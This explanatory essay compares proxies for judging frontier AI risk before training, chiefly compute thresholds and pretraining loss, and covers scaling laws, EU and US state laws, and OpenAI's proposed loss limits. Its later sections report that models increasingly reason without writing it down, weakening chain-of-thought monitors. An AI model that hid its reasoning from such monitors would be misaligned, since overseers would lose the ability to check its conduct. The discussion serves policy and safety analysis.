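# Judging an AI System's Risk Before It Is Built: Criteria Beyond Training Compute and How Well They Hold Up

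## What it means to judge an AI system's risk before it is built

Judging an AI system's risk before it is built means estimating, before the main training run, the chance that the finished system will cause very large harm, meaning mass casualties, major damage to infrastructure or loss of control over the system. "Severe risk" is the chance of any of these harms. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) describes the main goal of risk assessment as understanding how severe and how likely a potential harm is. Assessors can begin to estimate both by testing a finished system, but for a planned one they have only plans, budgets, small trial runs and earlier models to examine.

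Governments and companies often cannot wait for a system to be finished before judging its risk, because some precautions work only if they are in place early. For example, a developer that wants to protect a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) from theft needs security in place before the weights exist. Governments and companies therefore use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the risk. They often set a threshold for it, above which extra duties or scrutiny apply. Most rules so far have used training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). That choice became much harder to defend in 2026. Researchers and companies have proposed other proxies: the model's error in predicting text, forecasts of its capabilities, the developer's spending and research capacity, and the data,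 design and uses the developer plans.

### What outsiders can see of a planned run

A current case from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, shows how little outsiders may know about a training run before it starts. Late in 2026, Anthropic postponed pretraining its next flagship model from November to January 2027. (Pretraining is the long first phase, in which a model learns to predict a very large body of data.) InfoCity's *Anthropic поставил на паузу обучение новой модели Claude* (2026) attributes the delay to unfinished work on security and control. The dates come only from Anthropic. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the day the run begins. The post still accepts that something moved, because the company also mentioned a delay in its share prospectus, where a false statement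 carries legal risk. Neither account gives the run's size, describes its data or forecasts what the model will be able to do.

Guessing from past models is also unreliable. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said on 4 December 2026 that most Claude models released that year were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's compute. Laboratories usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*.

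The developer knows far more. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, note that a leading training run can need tens of thousands of chips, so companies have a strong reason to estimate its compute accurately in advance. More information becomes available at each later stage.

| Stage | What exists | What assessors can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Budget, chip orders, a design | Estimated compute, spending, intended data and uses |
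| Trial runs | Small models built with similar methods | Their prediction error and test scores, extrapolated to full size |
| Pretraining | A partly trained base model | Compute used so far, prediction error, first capability tests |
| Post-training | A model after further training | Capabilities, tendencies, resistance to misuse |
| Internal use | A working system inside the company | Behaviour under monitoring, effect on the speed of research |
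| Release | A system in customers' hands | Users, uses, incidents, harm |

Only the first two rows come before development. Trial runs can be quite informative about pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says that developers can use prediction error to forecast a model's strength after that phase. But the forecast does not cover the abilities added in post-training, which includes reinforcement learning (practice on tasks, with rewards for good results).

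Internal use has its own row because a model can pose risks before any customer sees it. Thieves can copy its weights, and the company can use it to speed up work on a more capable successor. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for such work, but exempts alignment, safety and security research. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which work is exempt.

### From inputs to harm

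A chain of causes leads from the plan to any eventual harm. Compute, data and methods determine the model's pretraining loss, which is its average error in predicting held-out text or code. Lower loss tends to bring more capability. The system's tendencies and safeguards then affect which of its capabilities it uses, and access and use determine who can do what with it.

In *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues work backwards along a longer version of this chain and draw two useful distinctions. The first is between what a system could do given suitable tools and what it can do with the tools and opportunities it actually has (its "affordances"). A model that cannot add two six-digit numbers may still get the sum if it can browse the web and find a calculator. The second is between what a system can do (its capability) and what it tends to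 do (its propensity). Some chatbots usually refuse harmful requests, but when users trick them into complying, it shows that the chatbots had the capability all along.

Heim and Koessler reduce the chain to three correlations, none of them perfect: compute with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk. The first is the most regular and is described by scaling laws. The second is less regular, since capabilities sometimes jump while loss falls smoothly, and on a few tasks larger models did worse until still larger ones recovered. The third depends heavily on conditions outside the model: how many people are willing and able to misuse it, whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, and how well society copes with attacks and failures. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) similarly criticizes compute as a measure because it doesn't account for how models spread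 and are used in the economy.

Each imperfect link in the chain from compute to loss to capability to risk makes the earlier measures weaker predictors of risk. Suppose, for illustration, that each link has a correlation of 0.8 (1 would be perfect), that the relationships are linear, and that the errors at the three links are unrelated. Capability then correlates with risk at 0.8, loss at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and compute at 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. A regulator can measure compute first, but it is the weakest predictor of the three. Nobody knows the true correlations, but earlier measures will predict risk less well whenever each link loses some information.

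Some information available early can bear closely on harm. For example, a developer may know from the start that it will give a system control of other software. Heim and Koessler doubt, however, that planned applications help much in judging general-purpose models, which by definition have many uses.

### Working out training compute

Compute has the attraction that an assessor can calculate it on paper. The usual approximation for pretraining is

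C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable weights) and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. The 6 comes from counting operations. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction, a multiplication and an addition, and in about four more when the training procedure works out how to adjust it. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens,

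C ≈ 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

which is above the 10²⁵ at which the European Union's AI Act presumes systemic risk.

Someone who knows nothing about the design can estimate the same number from the hardware. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip running at its full rated speed performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week. At that speed, the example run would take about 19,000 chips ten weeks. It would take longer in practice because chips rarely reach their rated speed.

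For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, N counts only the active ones. The formula also leaves out post-training. In 2024 Heim and Koessler thought this omission harmless for a threshold, because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pretraining. But they also cited estimates that post-training improvements could be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, which means that a step that barely changes the compute count can change the model a great deal.

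### How well a criterion ranks systems

A criterion can fail to flag a dangerous system (a miss) or flag a harmless one (a false alarm). *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, says compute thresholds may do both, excluding small models with harmful capabilities and overwhelming evaluators with large models that have only benign ones.

Suppose a regulator receives plans for 100 AI systems but has the staff to examine only 20. Ten of the systems would turn out to be dangerous and the other 90 harmless. If the regulator flags 20 plans, including seven of the dangerous ones, it misses three and raises 13 false alarms. It has caught 70% of the dangerous systems, but that percentage means little without the number flagged, because a regulator that flags all 100 plans would catch all ten.

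Lowering a threshold catches more dangerous systems but also flags more harmless ones, sometimes many for each additional dangerous one. *Small models, big threats* (2026) compares the computing power used in several harmful campaigns with what typical business and academic projects need. Limits low enough to block the campaigns would significantly disrupt those projects.

Rank correlation describes the whole ordering and does not depend on where the threshold sits. In Spearman's version, one ranks the systems by the criterion and again by risk, takes the difference d between each system's two ranks, and computes

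ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

for n systems. Identical orders give 1, opposite orders give −1, and unrelated ones give something near 0.

For example, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compared the pretraining loss of four OpenAI models with their scores on a capability index, which combines many benchmark results into one number. The figures come from IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. Rank 1 is the lowest loss or the highest score.

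| Model | Loss | Rank by loss | Capability score | Rank by capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 1 | 137 | 3 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 2 | 149 | 1 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 3.5 | 142.5 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 3.5 | 127 | 4 |

The squared differences are 4, 1, 2.25 and 0.25, which add up to 7.5, so ρ = 1 − 45/60 = 0.25, or 0.21 with the standard correction for the tie. Loss therefore only weakly predicts how these four models rank in capability. But Kaplan used these models to argue that same point, and four cases prove little. The comparison is also with capability rather than risk. Every test of this kind has that problem, because nobody can observe a system's true risk even after release. A dangerous system may, by luck, do no harm.

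A high rank correlation can mislead too. If a criterion ranks the 90 least risky of 100 systems perfectly but exactly reverses the order of the ten riskiest, its rank correlation is still 0.998. A regulator who used it and had time to examine only five systems would examine the sixth to tenth riskiest instead of the top five. For severe risk, then, how well a criterion ranks the riskiest systems matters more than its overall correlation.

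### Filters and verdicts

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the flag leads to. If the flag is a filter that only selects developers for notification and some tests, the developer of a harmless model loses time and money. If it is a verdict on what developers may do, it can lead to a ban, and then nobody can use the model.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish three kinds of threshold. They would use compute thresholds as an initial filter, to pick out systems for closer scrutiny and a few precautions such as better security. Capability thresholds, such as the ability to give instructions for acquiring a biological weapon, would trigger further safety measures or a pause. Risk thresholds set the highest acceptable probability of a given harm. In American aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that prevents continued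 safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. In principle, a verdict on an AI system should rest on a threshold like this, but Koessler and colleagues consider risk estimates for AI too unreliable for that. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds.

Heim and Koessler conclude from the same reasoning that the cruder the proxy, the less costly and less final the duties regulators should attach to it. Experts broadly accept this for compute. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The experts agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable (mean 1.20). They agreed less strongly with using compute to pick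 out systems for further scrutiny (mean 0.68), with respondents from private companies averaging −0.17 and everyone else 0.79.

A capability threshold needs a model to test, so almost any criterion that can be applied before development is a filter. Some proposals, however, use a proxy as a verdict. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that laboratories adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and stay within each limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to using it as a limit.

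### Six tests for a criterion

Heim and Koessler also list the features that make a measure useful to regulators. With small changes their list yields six tests for any criterion. Can assessors know it before development? Does it track risk? Can outsiders check it? Is it hard to game, is it cheap to measure, and does it stay valid when the technology changes? Their own first-pass grades, for four of the measures they considered, were these:

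| Measure | Known before development | Tracks risk | Outsiders can check | Hard to game | Easy to measure | Need for updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes | Medium | High | High | High | Medium |
| Loss | No | Medium to high | Medium | High | Medium to high | Medium |
| Capability tests | No | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium | Medium | Medium |
| Risk estimates | Yes | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |

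No measure is best on every criterion. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) describes a trade-off between how well a measure predicts risk and how easy it is to obtain: compute can be measured reliably but may be a poor proxy for risk, while statistics on use after release can reflect risk well but may be hard to collect.

The experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues strongly favoured checking systems against thresholds before deployment (1.46) but were close to neutral about checking before training (0.46), perhaps because they doubted that anyone could do it. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023) lists predicting capabilities before training as an open research problem, and a year later Heim and Koessler still thought such forecasts highly unreliable.

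The statement about checking by outsiders, by contrast, drew the most agreement in the survey, at 1.56. Compute does well on this criterion because a cloud provider can count operations without seeing a model's design. Loss does worse because each laboratory measures it on its own data and in its own units. As Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, readers can therefore compare the shapes of two companies' loss curves but not their heights.

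The test of whether a measure can be gamed draws on Goodhart's law, which Schuett and colleagues give as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". If a rule halts any model whose loss falls below 0.90, a developer near the line could adjust its training so that the figure comes out at 0.91, although the model is as strong as before. A loss of 0.91 indicated a weaker model before the rule, but may now show only that the developer adjusted the figure. Kaplan expects developers to do this and thinks they would give up almost nothing by it, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). Heim and Koessler graded loss as hard to game, but they did so more than two years before Pachocki's proposal. How a measure performed when nothing depended on it is weak evidence of how it will perform as a target.

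A proxy can also become less accurate without anyone gaming it. As algorithms become more efficient, developers need less compute to reach a given capability, so a fixed threshold misses more of the systems it would once have caught. Heim and Koessler treat this as ordinary progress rather than evasion. A regulator can respond to progress by updating the threshold, whereas gaming calls for a measure that is harder to manipulate. The surveyed experts said that thresholds should be "future-proof" (1.47), meaning frequently updated. Updating helps only while the proxy still tracks risk, so a robust criterion, one that performs acceptably across many plausible futures, may be worth more than the one that works best today. In 2024 Heim and Koessler expected any weakening of the link between compute and risk to be gradual. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025)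 judged the size of a training run unlikely to remain a sufficient proxy. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) used pretraining compute as its example of how a proxy can go wrong, because reinforcement learning and the computing power a model uses while answering had grown in importance.

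## The case for training compute as the first filter

Defenders of training compute agree that it is a crude measure of risk, but they argue that regulators need some easy way to decide which planned models to examine, and that no other measure works as well. Heim and Koessler made this case in August 2024. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at the Institute for Law & AI, presented it to lawyers in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. Transformer published a shorter defence for general readers, *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, in October 2024, a month after California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that relied on a compute threshold.

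All three would use compute as an initial filter and capability tests to decide which restrictions apply. Transformer aims the filter at "anticipated" risks, which come from abilities that no model has yet but that the next generation may have, such as giving an amateur real help with a biological weapon. In 2024, for example, a regulator could have set the threshold between the compute used to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and the amount its successor was likely to need. If tests of the new models found nothing dangerous, the regulator could raise the threshold for the following generation. Heim and Koessler add that developers should be able to drop any precautions the filter triggers once tests show they are unnecessary.

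### Why compute appeals to regulators

The argument depends mainly on the link between compute and capability. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an outside study for the European Commission's research service, reproduces a chart of 231 language models in which larger training runs reached lower loss. It reports a weaker link for actual tasks, where compute gives some indication of average performance across many benchmarks but does not reliably predict performance on any one of them. More capable models can do more harm if misused. Heim and Koessler add that people will use them more widely and rely on them more, which makes any failure more harmful. *Transformer* wrote in 2024 that the leading language models had consistently been those with the most training compute, but by 2026 that was in doubt.

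Compute is also a single number that can be compared across hardware, whereas data quality has many dimensions and benchmarks go out of date. Heim and Koessler argue that small errors in the count matter little because the compute used in leading training runs has been growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, an error of 30% is equivalent to a little over two months of growth.

Developers also know a model's training compute early. Erben and colleagues estimate that a developer can typically be sure of crossing a threshold one to three weeks before the final pretraining run begins, which leaves time to tighten security but little else. They also warn that a notice sent at this point may contain little information about risk, since the model does not exist yet.

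Outsiders can check training compute from cloud billing records. Cloud companies already charge by the chip-hour, as Pistillo and colleagues point out, so an inspector could work out a customer's total operations. A few companies dominate the market, which makes such checks easier to organise. But a developer that owns its data centres has no outside record-keeper, and Erben and colleagues consider it unclear whether the EU's AI Act gives regulators access to cloud companies' data.

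Finally, training runs that use more compute cost more. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting chips costs about $70 million for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP and about $7 million for one of 10²⁵ FLOP, assuming optimistic rental prices and excluding staff and earlier experiments. A threshold in this range therefore spares universities and most start-ups. This protection weakens over time because the compute a dollar buys has been doubling roughly every two years. If that trend continued, the $70 million run would cost about $35 million after two years and about $18 million after four, and a fixed threshold would cover smaller and smaller companies.

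### Where the law uses it

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 introduced the first compute threshold in force anywhere. President Trump revoked the order on taking office in January 2025, according to Pistillo and colleagues. Three American states have since passed laws that use the revoked order's threshold of 10²⁶, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

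| Law | Threshold (FLOP) | Main duties above it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶; 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Tell the government about planned and current runs, security measures and test results | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Duties apply since August 2025 |
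| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Publish a report on each new model, report critical safety incidents | Signed September 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Close to California's | Amended version signed March 2026 |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | 10²⁶ | Similar, plus yearly independent audits of large developers | Enacted mid-2026 |

Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes how amendments brought New York's law close to California's. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* says the audit provisions in Illinois go further than either law. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, from mid-2026, still gives the EU's training compute threshold as 10²⁵ floating-point operations. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) warns that the federal government may challenge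 or override some of the state laws.

The revoked order set a lower threshold for biology because specialised biological models need roughly 100 times less compute than general ones. Heim and Koessler were unsure that the lower threshold made sense, since researchers know little about how such models improve with scale, data quality matters more for them, and a regulator would have to watch the many groups that can afford the compute. The order's wording also left a gap. In an example from Pistillo and colleagues, a general model trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP on data that included every known protein sequence would have escaped both thresholds, because its data were not primarily biological.

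### What counts, and what happens at the line

The most detailed accounting rules are in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). A developer may estimate compute from the model's design, with the formula 6 × N × D given earlier, or from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L is the length of the run in seconds, H is each chip's peak speed, and U is the share of that speed the chips actually reach. Take 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which peak at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, running for 90 days at 40% of that speed:

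C = 20,000 × 7,776,000 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 ≈ 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

This run is over the European threshold and under the American ones. The developer's estimate need only be accurate to within 30%.

Under the Commission's guidelines, developers should generally count all compute that adds to the model's capabilities, including fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data (training text that another model writes). If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. The total excludes safety testing, failed experiments, synthetic data that anyone can download, and the training of a "parent" model from which a smaller one learns (distillation).

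California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) counts compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. If the developer in the example spent another 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on reinforcement learning, the total would come to just over 10²⁶ and the model would fall under the California law. In 2024 Heim and Koessler would have counted only the 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of pretraining, because scaling laws describe only that phase and because customers fine-tune models so often that recounting each time would be impractical. A year later Heim co-wrote the study by Erben and colleagues, which recommends counting all computation that directly adjusts the parameters of the released model. By then the Chinese company DeepSeek had put about 20% of the compute for its R1 model into post-training.

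In the EU, a developer should estimate its model's training compute before the large pretraining run starts. If the estimate is above 10²⁵ FLOP, it must notify the Commission within two weeks and explain how it calculated the figure. A developer whose estimate is lower must keep tracking compute, since later training may push the model over the threshold. A developer can argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones despite its compute, and may support this with forecast benchmark scores. It bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Promising good safeguards does not help its case, because the Commission holds that a model with safeguards still poses the underlying risk. Because developers can contest the classification, the European threshold works as a presumption, which is close to the filter that the defenders describe.

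A company that modifies someone else's model can also become responsible for it. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the company cannot find out how much compute that was and the original is a model with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP.

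California requires less before training. SB 53 covers a developer once it starts a training run intended to exceed 10²⁶ operations, but the developer's report on the model is due only when it releases the model to others. The developer must report safety incidents, normally within 15 days, whether or not it has released the model. Companies above a revenue limit have further duties.

### Who can move the line

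Every defender expects thresholds to need revision, but some reasons favor lowering them and others favor raising them. More efficient algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, but they also let more small companies build models near it, and exempting those companies is a reason to raise it. Another reason to raise it would be finding that models above it are harmless. Erben and colleagues advised the EU to move from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ because the lower threshold covered older models that probably posed no systemic risk. They wanted the threshold to cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced models, few enough for officials to examine properly.

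The European Commission can change its threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, while in California only the Legislature can make such a change. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definition every year and recommend changes, with the first recommendations due by 1 January 2027. The department took public comments until 1 June 2026. It must consider, among other things, whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, whether the definition is simple to apply, and whether outsiders can check it. Compute does well on all of these, so these criteria favour keeping a compute threshold, even if the number changes.

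A yearly review followed by a vote may be too slow. Heim and Koessler wanted the government to re-examine the American threshold at least every couple of months, and Erben and colleagues proposed reviewing the European one twice a year. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that the US Congress could authorise an agency to change a threshold first and take public comments afterwards.

A relative threshold avoids some of this work by moving automatically. It is set as a proportion of the largest training run so far, for example one tenth. Suppose the largest run uses 10²⁶ FLOP and that figure quadruples each year. The threshold starts at 10²⁵ FLOP and rises to 4 × 10²⁵ after one year and 1.6 × 10²⁶ after two, when it exceeds the compute used to train the model that was originally the largest.

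Some people prefer a compute threshold that moves with the most advanced models, because new dangers are most likely to appear in those models first and because it keeps the number of models under scrutiny manageable. Such a threshold also fits the AI Act, which defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models rather than by a fixed level.

The weakness of a relative threshold is that a model does not become harmless when a rival builds a bigger one. As algorithms improve, models just below a rising threshold may be more dangerous than those that were once above it. A relative threshold therefore suits a regulator who wants early warning of new abilities, but not one who wants to catch every model with a given ability. It also requires a reliable compute figure for the largest training run, which companies usually keep secret, and one enormous run could exempt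 everyone else. Erben and colleagues suggest tying the threshold to the overall trend among leading models to make it more robust. Heim and Koessler would let regulators override even an automatic threshold.

A third possibility is to change the unit to "effective compute", which adjusts for better algorithms much as economists adjust prices for inflation. A law might then refer to 10²⁵ FLOP "at 2023 levels". There is no agreed way to calculate effective compute, and Heim and Koessler advised against using it in regulation for now.

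### How developers could stay below it

Training with less compute produces a weaker model, so developers can't easily evade a threshold just by cutting compute. Pistillo and colleagues describe developers evading it in other ways, by training several models that are each below the threshold and combining their outputs, splitting up or outsourcing the work, or moving it to a country with looser rules. Moving abroad does little to avoid the EU's rules, which apply to any model sold there, wherever the developer is based. For the other methods, Pistillo and colleagues report proposals to monitor computing use below the threshold and to add further criteria.

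According to Transformer, a company is very unlikely to hide a large run outright, because it would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about it, with a good chance of getting caught. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators could detect hidden runs by requiring compute estimates from both the hardware and the model's design and comparing them, investigating models that perform unusually well for their declared compute, and protecting employees who report violations.

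These replies are convincing about fraud, but a developer may not need fraud to avoid the threshold. Suppose a company trains a parent model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and uses it to teach a smaller one that needs only 5 × 10²⁴. Under the Commission's guidelines, the smaller model stays below the European threshold, although much of its ability comes from the larger run. The parent may also be exempt if the company never sells it, since the AI Act's definition excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. Honest reporting would not reveal anything wrong. Erben and colleagues concede that every rule about what to count gives developers a reason to choose designs that satisfy the rule but defeat its purpose. They expect regulators to have to reassess the definition often.

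### Why not something else?

Finally, defenders compare compute with the alternative its critics often prefer, which is for regulators to measure dangerous capabilities directly. Transformer argues that without a filter, this would require expensive tests on every new model, thousands of them on models that plainly pose no such risk, and that only the largest companies could afford it. The tests also can't be run until a model exists. Even then, the results can mislead, because it is hard to prove that a model lacks an ability and, as Heim and Koessler note, companies can choose which tests to run.

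Other measures have their own faults. A developer can change a model's parameter count without changing its abilities much. A regulator can use the number of users to judge how far a failure would spread, but only after release. Direct estimates of risk are still unreliable and take a great deal of work. Regulators in other fields accept rough filters for similar reasons. In the United States, for example, the Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level, and conducts a full ecological risk assessment only if it does.

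The defenders conclude that compute is an imperfect first filter and that the alternatives are worse or come too late. This depends on what the alternatives can do and on whether large training runs continue to produce the most capable models. Heim and Koessler accepted the second condition in 2024, writing that regulators should add other measures to the extent that scaling laws stop holding.

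## The case for pretraining loss

Supporters of pretraining loss would judge a training run by its result instead of its size. Loss comes one step after compute in the chain from plans to harm, so it should predict capability better. It also falls when a developer finds a better training method, even if the run uses no more compute. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by Jakub Pachocki that OpenAI published on 22 November 2026, makes the fullest case for using loss and proposes common limits.

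Pachocki thinks pretraining creates most of a model's underlying intelligence, including abilities that nobody planned, and that prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then draw out particular abilities. If he is right, how well the model predicts is the closest available measure of its general ability.

### What OpenAI measured

At each point in a text, a language model gives a probability to every token that might come next. If it gave the actual next token a probability p, its loss at that point is −ln p. Pretraining loss is the average over a text the model has not seen, and OpenAI calls it log-perplexity. Perplexity itself is e raised to that power. For a loss of 0.76,

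perplexity = e^0.76 ≈ 2.14,

which means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it had to pick from 2.14 equally likely tokens. Put another way, it typically gives the right token a probability of 1/2.14, or 47%.

OpenAI's test text is a fixed snapshot of its own code, which it keeps out of the training data, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Pachocki chose it because OpenAI's researchers rely on it most. He starts the series at GPT-3.5 because the data OpenAI trained earlier models on makes code a poor test of them. The last three columns of the table below convert his figures and give the abilities he links to each.

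| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | Abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | Productive step-by-step written reasoning |
| A 2026 model | about 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Solving open problems in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | about 50% | Unknown |

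Pachocki expects the last row to bring new "transformative capabilities", but he does not know what they will be, and companies may not be testing for them. OpenAI is already close to that row. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) reports a loss of 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's best released model, and 0.732 for an unreleased model from November. The unreleased model is nearly halfway from Astra to 0.70.

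He therefore asks developers to have shared norms for evaluating models in that range, and for attacking the safety arguments made about them, by the time anyone first uses such models. He also asks them to agree on the first of his common limits and on a concrete milestone to reach before crossing it. His example is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out that he set neither a first limit nor a date.

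### Estimating loss before a run

Heim and Koessler marked loss as unknown before development. That is true of the measured figure, but a developer can forecast it. The developer trains many small models of different sizes on different amounts of data, fits a curve to their losses and extends the curve to the planned size. Researchers call such a curve a scaling law, and its usual form is

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

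where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is a floor, the loss that would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the penalty for a finite model and the third is the penalty for finite data.

The best-known constants come from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models, the largest with about 16 billion parameters, and one of their fits gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. They also trained a much larger model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. For a model of that size, the formula gives

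L = 1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 ≈ 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94.

With ten times the compute, split evenly between a larger model and more data, N and D each grow by a factor of about 3.16. The two penalties shrink to 0.056 and 0.118, and the loss falls to about 1.86, which removes a little under a third of the gap between the model's loss and the floor.

These numbers describe the methods, data and tokens of 2022, and they aren't comparable with OpenAI's 0.76. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the data from a chart in the DeepMind paper and found that the published curve fitted it poorly. Their own fit puts the floor at about 1.82. With their constants, the two losses come to 1.97 and 1.92. The two fits' forecasts for Chinchilla differ by only about 0.04, but the new fit puts its loss 0.16 above the floor instead of 0.25. Researchers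 can therefore forecast the next model's loss fairly well while disagreeing about how much improvement is left.

Better methods lower the whole curve. If a new technique halved the compute needed for any given loss, a run of Chinchilla's size would reach a loss of about 1.91 instead of 1.94, by the original constants. A forecast from old trial runs would be too high, so the developer has to run new trials with the new technique. An outsider without the trial results cannot make the forecast. To use loss before development, a regulator would have to require developers to hand over their forecasts and enough of the trial data to check them.

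The developer can measure loss continually during the training run and stop when the loss reaches a limit. The developer can do this before reinforcement learning, whereas most capability tests are informative only after it.

### Why loss might be better than compute

Two DeepMind models show that training runs with similar compute can produce different results. Gopher, the earlier model, had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. It used about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, close to Chinchilla's 6 × 10²³, so a compute threshold would have treated the two almost alike. The formula gives a loss of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla, and Chinchilla did better on most tests.

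Kaplan objects to a limit, but he agrees with Pachocki here. According to 机器之心, he argues that better algorithms have driven so much of the recent progress that loss now reflects a model's real ability far better than total training compute does. He thinks a company could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run.

Pachocki expects this to matter more as AI takes over research. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year when it switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, and a series of groundbreaking results followed. He thinks research on pretraining could change just as suddenly, perhaps as soon as 2027. AI already contributed to the design of OpenAI's most recent models, though he credits most of their improvement to long-term research and investment in compute. If AI systems found a series of better training methods,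 loss would fall while compute stayed the same, and a regulator who tracked only training compute would miss the improvement.

Loss also stays useful for longer than benchmarks do. The tests that researchers used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 were largely useless for GPT-4, which got nearly everything right, and most of today's tests would have been pointless for GPT-2. Developers can keep measuring loss as models improve, without deciding in advance which abilities to look for.

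Lower pretraining loss may also make models harder to oversee. Developers supervise many models by reading their written reasoning, which works only if the models write out the reasoning that matters. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in November 2026 that models' ability to reason without writing it down closely tracks improvements in pretraining. 机器之心 describes the same pattern in terms of loss, saying that models complete more tasks without written reasoning as loss falls. This links loss to severe risk independently of benchmark scores. If lower loss makes existing monitors less reliable, developers have a reason to hold loss steady until they have better ones, which is why Pachocki ties his limit to a milestone in monitoring.

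### Blind spots

Pachocki himself lists four weaknesses of pretraining loss, including that it is hard to compare across companies and that it leaves out advances made after pretraining. For example, teaching a model to reason step by step greatly increases what it can do without lowering its loss.

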